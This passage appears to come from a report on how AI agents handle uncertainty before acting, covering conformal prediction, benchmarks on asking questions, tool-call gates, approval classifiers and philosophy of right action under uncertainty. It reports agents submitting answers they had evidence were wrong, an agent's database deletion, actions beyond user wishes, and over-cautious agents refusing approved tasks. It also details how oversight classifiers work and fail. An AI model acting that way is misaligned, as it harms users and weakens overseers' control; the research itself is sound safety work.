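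Agreement between models can also mislead. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict whether coding tasks would succeed before any work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

The probe has a timing problem similar to that of stated confidence. Mammen and colleagues average the model's activations over all the actions in a run, so their score describes the whole run. Stopping a particular refund would require a probe that uses the activations just before the refund call, and that probe would need separate testing.

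### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a rule for when to ask, with a chosen limit on the error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that use a language model to plan. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, is meant to ask which bowl the person wants.

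The online shop could use the same method when a customer asks for a refund of "the wrong charge" and three charges could fit:

1. **Collect past cases.** The shop takes 99 similar requests for which it knows which charge the customer meant.
2. **Score them.** For each request, the model gives every option a probability. The score is 1 minus the probability it gave the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
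3. **Set a threshold.** To keep the error rate to 10%, the shop sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest. In general, with *N* cases and an error rate of *ε*, it takes the score in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, rounding up. Suppose this score is 0.75.
4. **Filter the options.** For a new request, the agent keeps every charge with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75, or 25%.
5. **Act or ask.** If exactly one charge remains, the agent refunds it. Otherwise it asks the customer.

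If the model gives the three charges 60%, 28% and 12%, two remain and the agent asks. If the model gives them 90%, 7% and 3%, only the first remains and the agent refunds it.

The method works because a new request from the same mix as the 99 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the correct charge passes the filter. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but a worse model has to ask more often. On kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, and the rate of correct plans was about the same with both.

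The guarantee holds on average over all cases, including those in which the agent asks. Suppose the agent asks about 60 of 100 requests and issues the other 40 refunds without asking. All ten permitted errors could be among those 40, so a quarter of those refunds could be wrong.

Ren and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out its plan, and that the person answers truthfully. KnowNo can handle doubt about which bowl someone wants, but the guarantee doesn't cover the mistake if the robot's object detector mislabels the metal bowl as plastic. Similarly, a shop's threshold can't correct a wrong order number in a billing record.

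The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, whose monthly charges look like duplicates, it has to collect new cases and set a new threshold.

A guarantee for single steps doesn't carry over to long tasks. If each of ten independent steps has a 90% chance of keeping the correct option, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. An agent's actions also affect what it sees next, so its steps aren't independent draws from the same distribution. Ren and colleagues get around this by treating a whole sequence of steps as one case and scoring it by the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability. This restores the guarantee for new sequences of the same kind, but the robot has to ask for help often. In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm succeeded in 74% and asked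 for help in 92%.

Later robotics research has extended the idea. *Explore until Confident* (2024) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot has seen enough of a building to answer a question. *Introspective Planning* (2024) combines conformal prediction with examples of reasoning about ambiguous requests to reduce the robot's unnecessary questions. This approach is harder to apply to an agent with a general command line, because its possible actions must first be narrowed to a short list.

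### Whether agents ask for missing information

Agents can also decide for themselves when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 database and programming tasks, each with three to five gaps. A gap might be a missing definition, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be, or a conflict between two requirements. The agent can question a simulated person, who answers only if the question targets one of the gaps.

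The main measure of asking, Ask-F1, combines precision *P*, the share of questions that target a gap, with recall *R*, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. On the programming tasks, none of the four models in the main comparison solved more than 10% when they had to ask.

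The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 often acted on a wrong belief without noticing a gap in what it knew. In one task, it used a database column even though its instructions stated that the column didn't exist. Claude was more likely to notice a problem and carry on. The researchers examined 20 database failures in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up when it could have asked. In 8 of them, it submitted an answer despite having explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

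These results are from spring 2026, and newer models do much better. In early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked second with 77.3, while Opus 4.6 scored 38.3. The measure used for the ranking isn't given, and the Opus 4.6 score matches neither the pass rate nor the Ask-F1 in the original paper, so the ranking can't be compared directly with the paper's results.

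Telling an agent to ask can help a lot, but the effect depends on the agent. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave several coding agents a tool for asking questions and detailed instructions on asking. The share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Codex responded strongly to being told that it would fail if it didn't ask. Claude Code responded more to the removal of a clause that let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer.

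### How late an answer can come

An agent can't ask every useful question at the start, because it discovers some gaps only while working. When the HiL-Bench researchers took away Opus 4.6's access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. But an agent that works longer before asking may have more to undo.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps an agent at different points in a task. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it after the agent had taken a set fraction of the actions it normally needed. The agent couldn't ask for it sooner. The table shows the share of cases solved in at least one of three attempts, for short tool-use tasks and for coding.

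| When the information arrives | Goal missing, tool use | Input missing, tool use | Goal missing, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% of the way through** | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| **30%** | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| **50%** | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| **70%** | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| **90%** | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| **Never** | 40% | 33% | 46% |

If an agent doesn't know the goal of a tool-use task, it needs to find out almost immediately. A missing input, such as which data source to use, matters less at first, perhaps because the agent can work out some of it by exploring.

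In the coding results, learning the goal raised the success rate from 46% to 71% even when the agent was 90% of the way through the task, possibly because an agent can rewrite code before submitting it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

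Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple limit. If *C*(*t*) is the fraction of actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing information, then

value of the answer at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

This assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, but it can often undo changes to code, though not a sent payment. For an irreversible action, the answer mainly needs to arrive before the agent acts, however far into the task that is.

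On their own, the models asked questions late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions, 3% compared with 11%.

### Training a model to ask or doubt

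HiL-Bench also describes training Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. On new tasks, the trained model found more of the gaps, asked a larger share of relevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model probably learned something more general than a list of typical database questions.

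The reward encourages a model to ask even when its question will probably miss a gap. A question with probability *p* of targeting a gap earns 0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 25%, even before counting the points at the end. A user who dislikes interruptions might want a higher threshold. Every HiL-Bench task also has at least three gaps, so this training never rewards a model for recognising that a request is complete. Adding complete tasks, like the paired versions in AgentAbstain, would penalise a model that asks every time.

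Another approach is to train the agent's stated confidence. Hathidara rewards a confidence of *c* with

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, and only 0.43 by stating 90%, so it does best by being honest.

Training a small agent on recorded runs raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 on simulated household tasks and from 0.46 to 0.85 on web shopping. But a predictor that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and the amount it had written scored 0.79 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained confidence still scored 0.63 and 0.81, so the agent had learned more than to be less confident on long runs, especially in shopping.

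Training a model's confidence doesn't by itself make an agent stop, because somebody still has to set the confidence level below which it should stop. Neither experiment tested whether the trained model would hold back a harmful deletion or payment.

### What developers tell their models to do

In its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks for special caution with potentially destructive actions, because pausing for a person's confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. To avoid long waits, Claude can ask a question and keep working on something else, or make choices that are easy to reverse. The constitution also says Claude should check consequential approvals against other available information. If another agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat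 it only as a report that somebody approved the action.

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI also tells models to limit side effects, prefer reversible steps, and treat text from tools and web pages as information, not instructions. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Faithfulness alone doesn't prevent factual mistakes, since an agent can delete the wrong folder while trying to do what the user wants.

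These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they don't show whether the models behave that way. Mythos 5.1 still accepted unverifiable claims of authorization, and the models in AgentAbstain were no more cautious about tasks that would change something than about tasks that wouldn't. Stricter rules in an agent's prompt can make it more careful, but can also make it refuse work the user has approved.

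Even a model that follows the guidance will pause only if it recognises that an action is destructive, and the agent at PocketOS may not have recognised that.

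## Checks that run outside the model

Developers can also put a gate, software that inspects each call before it takes effect, between the model and its tools. A gate works whether or not the model flags any uncertainty, but it tests only the premises it has been configured to test.

### How a gate handles one deletion

Suppose the online shop's agent is tidying up after a test and wants to delete a disk named "orders-test", which it believes holds only test data. A gate could handle the request like this:

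1. The model writes a call to the deletion tool with the disk's ID, disk-17. The harness holds the call instead of running it.
2. The gate checks that the call has every required field, including an ID that matches exactly one disk. If something is missing, it returns an error that names the field.
3. The gate asks the hosting company which services use disk-17 and when one of them last wrote to it.
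4. The gate looks for an approval of this particular deletion from someone entitled to give it.
5. The gate runs the call, refuses it, or sends it to a person.

Here, the hosting company reports at step 3 that the shop's live checkout is writing to disk-17. The gate blocks the call and returns the reason, so the agent can look for the right disk. If no service had been using disk-17, the call would have reached step 4. Nobody has approved the deletion, so the gate would have sent the request to the shop's engineer for approval.

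The gate reads the hosting company's record directly, so the agent's belief about the disk doesn't affect the check. But if the developer had left out step 3, the engineer would have seen a request to delete "orders-test" and might well have approved it.

### A trial with seven models

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a gate on their 144 simulated tasks in human resources and server administration. They ran each of seven models under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no policy and was prompted to work efficiently and not delay. In the second, it had a written policy to avoid guessing unclear details and to make sure the user wanted any sensitive operation. The third condition added a gate that checked each call for required fields, and a separate model, GPT-4o, read the conversation to judge whether the user had approved the action.

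| Model | Held back when something was missing: no policy / written policy / gate | Acted when nothing was missing: no policy / written policy / gate |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 53.3% / 83.3% / 90.0% | 79.2% / 4.2% / 91.7% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 68.3% / 77.5% / 90.0% | 70.8% / 79.2% / 83.3% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 50.8% / 63.3% / 87.5% | 91.7% / 83.3% / 75.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 69.2% / 75.8% / 90.8% | 25.0% / 4.2% / 75.0% |
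| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 61.7% / 75.8% / 90.0% | 29.2% / 8.3% / 79.2% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 80.0% / 81.7% / 90.8% | 45.8% / 62.5% / 91.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 74.2% / 77.5% / 88.3% | 54.2% / 66.7% / 83.3% |

The written policy made every model more cautious but three of them nearly useless. GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 authorized tasks without the policy and only one with it, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With the gate, all seven models held back in 87.5 to 90.8% of the hazardous cases and carried out 75 to 91.7% of the authorized tasks.

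The gate may not account for all of that recovery. The prompt in the gate condition also told the agent not to ask again if the user had already approved the action. The written-policy condition lacked this instruction, which addresses exactly the problem GPT-4o had.

The trial also provides little evidence about unchecked beliefs. Only 24 of the 120 hazardous cases involved a verification gap, and the gate checked the current state only after the action. In one example, the agent restarts a server, and the gate then checks up to five times whether the server's status has changed. This catches an agent that wrongly assumes the restart worked, but it wouldn't stop an agent from restarting the wrong server.

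Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9 to 12.5% of hazardous cases to runs in which the agent declined on its own and never called a tool. If so, many of the gate's apparent misses did no harm. The 144 cases consist of only 24 originals and five paraphrases of each, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

### Rules that read the database

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates that check facts before an agent acts. It used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without producing an error message.

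The researchers wrote four rules that read the database before the agent changes it. The cancellation rule looks up the fare, the booking time, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. With the rules, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents handled it correctly in 16 of 16 attempts with the rules and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

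The rules varied greatly in accuracy. All 161 of the cancellation rule's blocks were right, but 40 of the baggage rule's 42 blocks were wrong. A third rule, which stops an agent from changing a record it hasn't opened, comes closest to a general test for unverified beliefs, and 70 of its 90 blocks were right. Reddy and colleagues count a block as wrong if the reference solution makes the same change, so the other 20 may include unsupported changes that happened to be correct.

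Blocking a wrong action doesn't guarantee the agent will find the right one. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same rule and failed all five attempts. The gates also didn't help in the retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden changes. A company that controls its own tools can therefore build such rules into them.

Applying the rule to the call itself matters. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared two ways of making an agent complete a verification step before it writes to a record. One design divided the work into phases and limited what the agent could do in each. It made 4.4% of its writes too early, about the same as an agent with no restrictions, and its success rate fell from 46% to 20%. The other design blocked every write until the verification had succeeded. None of its 467 writes came too early, and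 it completed 49% of the tasks.

### Checking whether a call can work as written

Some premises are about the tool call itself, such as whether a file exists or a program accepts a certain option. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested ways to check such premises with fixed rules and no language model. It distinguishes a clean failure, where the agent gets an error and can try again, from a silent failure, where the action takes effect in the wrong place and nothing reports a problem.

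For shell commands, the verifier checks that the command has valid syntax, that the program is installed, and that the program's help text lists each option. The test had 9,930 commands, four-fifths of them deliberately invalid. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10% of the valid ones. The first two checks caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. The third check caused all the false alarms because it missed some genuine options in the help text.

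A 10% false-alarm rate is a bigger problem in ordinary work, where most commands are valid. If 10 of every 1,000 commands were invalid, the verifier would catch nine or ten of them and reject 99 valid ones. Althoubi's proposed gate therefore blocks a command only if it fails one of the first two checks, and gives a warning if it fails the third.

Code edits can fail silently when a file changes after the agent reads it. If an agent decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but another program adds a line at the top before the edit arrives, the edit overwrites the wrong lines. In Althoubi's test of 640 edits, a one-line shift caused silent corruption in 99.1% of cases when the edit used line numbers. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never failed silently, because they produced an error if the text wasn't there. A stricter version, which rejects an edit unless it finds one clear match,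 made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. However, it applied only 51% of edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for looser matching.

Althoubi states that the verifier "does not judge whether the intended change is correct", so a well-formed command to delete the production database passes every check. The tests also used artificial errors. The only real model output was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid, so the study can't show how often agents make these mistakes.

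*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined real errors in 4,398 coding runs. In 43.9% of the runs, the agent made at least one call that relied on a false assumption, most often that a file or module existed. The paper's program works out what each call presupposes and looks for it in the project. For example, a command to run the test "test_tokenize" presupposes that the test file exists and contains a test with that name.

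Among 2,508 labelled calls from failed runs, StateMirror found 72% of those with a false premise, and 94% of its warnings were right. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds, while language models given the same job took 15 to 18 seconds and were less accurate. Agents corrected at least 95% of the calls they were warned about.

Most hallucinated beliefs about things that don't exist do little damage, because a command that names a missing file, for example, usually just fails. StateMirror cut the time agents spent on 79 tasks by 15.8% without changing how many they solved. It isn't designed to find false beliefs about things that do exist, which are more dangerous. For example, an agent might think a disk is spare when it is in use.

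### A visual check before each click

An agent that works by clicking on a screen often has no record for a gate to query. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision model as the gate. The system turns a repeated desktop task into a script. Before each click, keystroke or other change, the vision model receives the current view of the screen, the next action, its purpose and the steps so far, and checks whether the action should run now. For instance, it might detect that a cookie notice is covering the form the script is about to fill in.

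The gate uses the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

*p*(no) = P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

The gate blocks the action if *p*(no), the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", is at least 0.78. For example, if the model gives "no" a probability of 0.60 and "yes" 0.15, with the rest going to other words, *p*(no) is 0.80 and the gate blocks the action.

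To choose the threshold, the developer runs the checker on completed scripts without letting it block anything. Any action it would have blocked in a successful run counts as a mistake. The developer decides what share of successful runs the gate may interrupt, then chooses the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. This doesn't calibrate the model's confidence, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that 78% of actions with that score are wrong.

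Suh and colleagues then ran working scripts from unexpected states, which produced 24 actions that the gate should have blocked. With the vision model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the gate let 17 of them through and wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs. With Qwen3.8-27B, it let 6 through but interrupted 9.4 to 25% of correct runs. The gate might do worse elsewhere with either model, because the researchers had added instructions to cover cases that an earlier version missed in these same states.

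The method treats a wrong interruption as worse than a missed error, assuming that other safeguards cover irreversible actions. A shop would want a lower threshold for interrupting payments. Each check takes about 1.5 seconds. The gate can't help when an agent sends an email through an API, because nothing appears on the screen.

### Making a wrong belief cheaper

Other measures limit the damage from a false belief without correcting it. Abdelwahab describes several that Railway had before the PocketOS deletion or added after it.

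A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes, displays them for review, and applies them only when the user deploys them. A dry run of a clean-up script would list every file the script would delete. A person or another program still has to compare that list with the task.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. If there is a 2% chance that somebody needs the $1,000 folder, deleting it permanently has an expected loss of $20. If the owner would notice nine out of ten mistakes before the deletion becomes permanent, the expected loss falls to $2 plus the cost of restoring the folder, even though the agent is no better informed.

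Backups help only if the same command can't delete them. Railway now delays deleting both a volume and its backups. Narrow credentials can stop a mistake altogether, as a staging-only token would probably have done at PocketOS. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach, and leaves no token on the user's disk for an agent to find.

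Delayed deletion can itself create the false belief that a deletion failed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer complained that the system reported success but the volume was still there. According to an automated reply, the deletion had taken effect and the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume. A tool response such as "scheduled for deletion on Friday at 10:00" would make this less likely.

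If the agent writes the confirmation question, it can pass on its own false belief. It might ask "Delete the unused test disk?", and a person who trusts that description will agree. The software should fill in the target and its recent activity from its own records: "Delete disk-17? The live checkout wrote to it 40 seconds ago."

### People who approve everything

Even a well-worded confirmation request doesn't help if the user doesn't read it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That could mean that nearly all the requests are safe, so the company ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 testers to do a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about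 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users.

One remedy is to ask users less often, and about larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give users more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that they read some of what they approve.

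Another approach is to have a model review the routine calls. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project freely, and sends most other actions to a classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, but these commands were meant to be obvious, and real cases are harder. Anthropic also benefits if its customers accept fewer interruptions. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

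The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the results that tools return. This protects it from instructions an attacker has planted in those results. It also means that if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. For this reason, the classifier is strict about what it allows. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block that call, because the user never identified the job.

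Anthropic has since let the classifier check some facts directly. The classifier now receives a project's current status before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Who writes the rules

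Somebody has to decide what each tool requires. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think a small team can do this for a limited set of tools. With hundreds of tools, the work also needs people who know each field and have the authority to set policy. Mistakes are easy to make, as the baggage rule shows.

A language model can write the first draft of these checks. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model uses a company's policy to write both code that checks records and yes-or-no questions that a smaller model answers from the conversation. An answer counts as "no" only if the smaller model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. The system wrote 86 questions for six airline tools, and a filter dropped 17 because they flagged too many sample calls.

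In the airline tasks, the share completed on all three attempts rose for four models and fell for two. In the telecom tasks, it rose for all eight models, but the system also stopped agents from giving up too early there, which probably explains part of the gain.

Rules also have to cover checks that fail to give a usable result. Reddy and colleagues' gates let the call through if the rule crashes, and Suh and colleagues' gate does so if the vision model outputs neither yes nor no. In *Think Before You Act*, an agent that has revised a blocked call twice can make its next attempt without any check. Letting calls through keeps agents from getting stuck, and it is reasonable for changes that are easy to undo. For a permanent deletion, the gate should refuse the call or send it to a person.

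A team could add rules gradually, starting with the few tools that can do lasting damage. It could run each new rule in the background, as Suh and colleagues do with their threshold, to see how many good tool calls the rule would have stopped.

### When the facts change after the check

A gate can check a fact correctly and still allow a mistake if the fact changes before the action takes effect. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that it is hard to avoid on the web because a page can change while the model is deciding what to click, and the browser cannot combine the check and the click into one step. The paper proposes checking again immediately before the action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier study combined three remedies and reduced the share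 of runs with this kind of flaw only from 12% to 8%.

If a gate reads the current state when the agent makes the call, things have less time to change before the action than if the agent relies on a check from ten minutes earlier. Waiting for a person's approval lengthens that time. A service may start using disk-17 while the shop's engineer is deciding whether to approve its deletion, so the gate should repeat its check after she approves.

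Some tools can check a condition as part of the action. The gate could send the hosting company an instruction to delete disk-17 only if no service is using it, and the company's software would test the condition and delete the disk in a single step. Similarly, an edit that quotes the text to be replaced changes the file only if that text is still there. This protects only against what the condition covers, so the instruction could still delete an unused disk that holds the only copy of last year's invoices.

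## Whether to judge the agent by its belief, its evidence or the facts

Even a careful agent with good checks on its actions will sometimes act on a false belief, and someone must then decide whether it did wrong. The answer can depend on the facts, the agent's evidence, or what the agent believed. Philosophers have argued over these three standards for more than a century, mostly using examples of doctors and rescuers, and many of their arguments also apply to AI agents that issue refunds and delete files.

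### Three standards

Zimmerman (2008), in *Living with Uncertainty*, separates the standards with the case of Jill, a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first drug would in fact be best for him, Jill believes the second would be, and the evidence available to her supports the third. She ought to give him the first drug on a fact-relative judgment, the second on a belief-relative judgment, and the third on an evidence-relative judgment.

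Zimmerman calls these the Objective, Subjective and Prospective Views, but other philosophers use the words differently. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, calls an act "subjectively right" if it is what the agent ought to do given what he has reason to believe, which is an evidence-relative standard. He adds that unreasonable beliefs cannot justify an act.

People are often drawn to more than one standard at once. Holly Smith, in *Subjective Rightness*, describes a security guard who expects the elevators to fail after a plane hits his building, so he sends the office workers down the stairs. The stairs take too long and everyone dies. It is tempting to say both that he acted rightly and that he acted wrongly.

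One response is that "ought" has several meanings and that each standard is correct for one of them. Zimmerman objects that this doesn't help Jill. If she asks an adviser what to prescribe and hears a different drug for each meaning, she still has to pick one. A developer is in a similar position, because they have to decide whether the refund agent opens C2's record before paying.

### When the right choice is certain not to be the best

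In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known argument against judging an agent by the facts. In Zimmerman's version of his case, drug B would partly cure the patient. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but his doctor, Jill, can't tell which. The table uses Zimmerman's numbers, as reported in Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011).

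| Option | Possible results | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | Full cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| **Drug B** | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| **Drug C** | Full cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| **No drug** | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Jill knows that either A or C would be better than B, yet almost everyone who has written about the case agrees that she should prescribe B. The case also rules out the advice to do whatever is most likely to be best, because drug A has a 50% chance of being best and drug B has none. The right choice depends on how good or bad each result would be, as well as how likely it is.

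A check before an irreversible action is like drug B. The table uses the earlier example of the folder that costs $1,000 to lose, saves $1 if deleted and costs 10 cents to check.

| | Nobody needs the folder (98%) | Somebody needs it (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete now** | $1.00 | −$1,000 | −$19.02 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Check first** | $0.90 | −$0.10 | $0.88 |

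Checking isn't the best option in either column, because an agent that already knew the answer would save the 10 cents. If the right act is always the one with the best actual result, every check that costs anything is a mistake. This is a serious problem for using that standard to teach agents when to check.

The three standards lead to different verdicts in a case from Donald Regan's 1980 book on utilitarianism. In the version that Kolodny and MacFarlane discuss in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts and the water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

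| Action | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| **Block shaft A** | All ten live | All ten drown |
| **Block shaft B** | All ten drown | All ten live |
| **Block neither** | Nine live | Nine live |

Suppose the miners are in shaft A, the evidence favours neither shaft, and the rescuer is convinced on a hunch that they are in shaft B. By the facts, he should block A and save all ten. By the evidence, he should block neither, because blocking either one saves only five on average. By his belief, he should block B, which drowns everyone. Better evidence would justify blocking a shaft only if it made him more than 90% sure where the miners were.

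### The case for judging by the facts

In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham (2021) defends the fact-relative standard by separating wrongdoing from blame. In his example, Chen can help Gomez look for her wallet by turning on a light. Everything Chen knows suggests that the switch is ordinary, but it is wired to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Graham argues that Chen does something terrible if she flips it, though many people think she does nothing wrong. He also argues that nobody should blame her, much as nobody should blame a person who mistakenly takes someone else's identical jacket from a cloakroom. He adds that Chen would be to blame if she refused to flip the switch, because as far as she knew she would be refusing to help for no reason.

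The usual objection is that people can't follow a standard that depends on facts they don't have. Graham answers that they can combine it with a theory of decision-making. Someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life go well can still make sensible choices about an uncertain future by considering how much pleasure each option might bring and how likely it is. In the same way, a person can consider how wrong an act would be in each possible situation and how likely each situation is.

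He can also answer the three-drug case this way. A conscientious doctor wants above all to avoid the most serious wrongs, and killing a patient is far worse than curing one only partly. Jill can therefore choose drug B while knowing that it is a minor wrong. Zimmerman has replied that this position differs from his own only in terminology. In the folder case, at least, both philosophers could recommend checking before deleting, though they would disagree about whether to call the check right or a very small wrong.

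Another argument for judging the agent by the facts concerns advice. In a 2010 paper, Graham imagines that he has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m. All his evidence indicates that it isn't 6 yet, but a friend knows that it is and tells him he is obliged to turn on the light. The friend seems to be right, although nothing in Graham's evidence supports her. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, replies that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. She thinks the friend's remark is short for "the evidence from my point of view points to" turning on the light. If a colleague walked in and told Jill to prescribe a different drug, Jill would ask what the colleague knew.

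Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt that advice is so easy to explain. If a rescuer says that he ought to block neither shaft, and an adviser who knows where the miners are says "No, you ought to block shaft A", the two appear to disagree. They would not disagree if each were only summarising different evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that neither the facts nor the rescuer's own knowledge explains how people use "ought", and they propose a different account of its logic.

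Post-incident reviews raise the same difficulty. An engineer who has seen both order numbers might write that the agent should not have refunded C2. Her comment is useful information about the charge, but it counts as criticism of the agent's decision only if the agent could have seen those numbers too.

### The case for judging by the evidence

Zimmerman's main argument for the evidence-relative standard uses the three-drug case. He claims that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. Jill is conscientious, and she prescribes drug B though she knows another drug would be better. He concludes that her choice can't be wrong, so the fact-relative standard must be false.

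This argument needs more than ordinary uncertainty. According to a review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a doctor who accepts the fact-relative standard but doesn't know which treatment is best will conclude that she doesn't know what she ought to do. If she then chooses a safe treatment, she isn't choosing something she believes to be wrong. Jackson's case is meant to avoid this problem, because the doctor is certain that the safe drug isn't the best one.

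Smith argues that Zimmerman's reasoning proves too much. In her counterexample, a doctor, Harry, is treating a patient with a tremor and has no idea how likely the various results are. He does know the worst possible result of each option, which on a scale like the one for Jill's drugs is −30 for doing nothing, −110 for one treatment and −160 for the other. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, because either treatment might leave the patient unable to use a hand. Harry would then knowingly do what is wrong by the evidence-relative standard, so Zimmerman's argument would defeat his own view as well. It would instead support a rule of avoiding the worst possible loss, but only until someone found a similar case against that rule.

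Smith also questions the starting claim. Suppose Jill is 99.998% sure that the fact-relative standard is correct, and therefore that prescribing drug B is wrong. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to risk doing wrong, but not to do what she believes is wrong. Smith sees no reason why the remaining 0.002% of doubt should matter so much.

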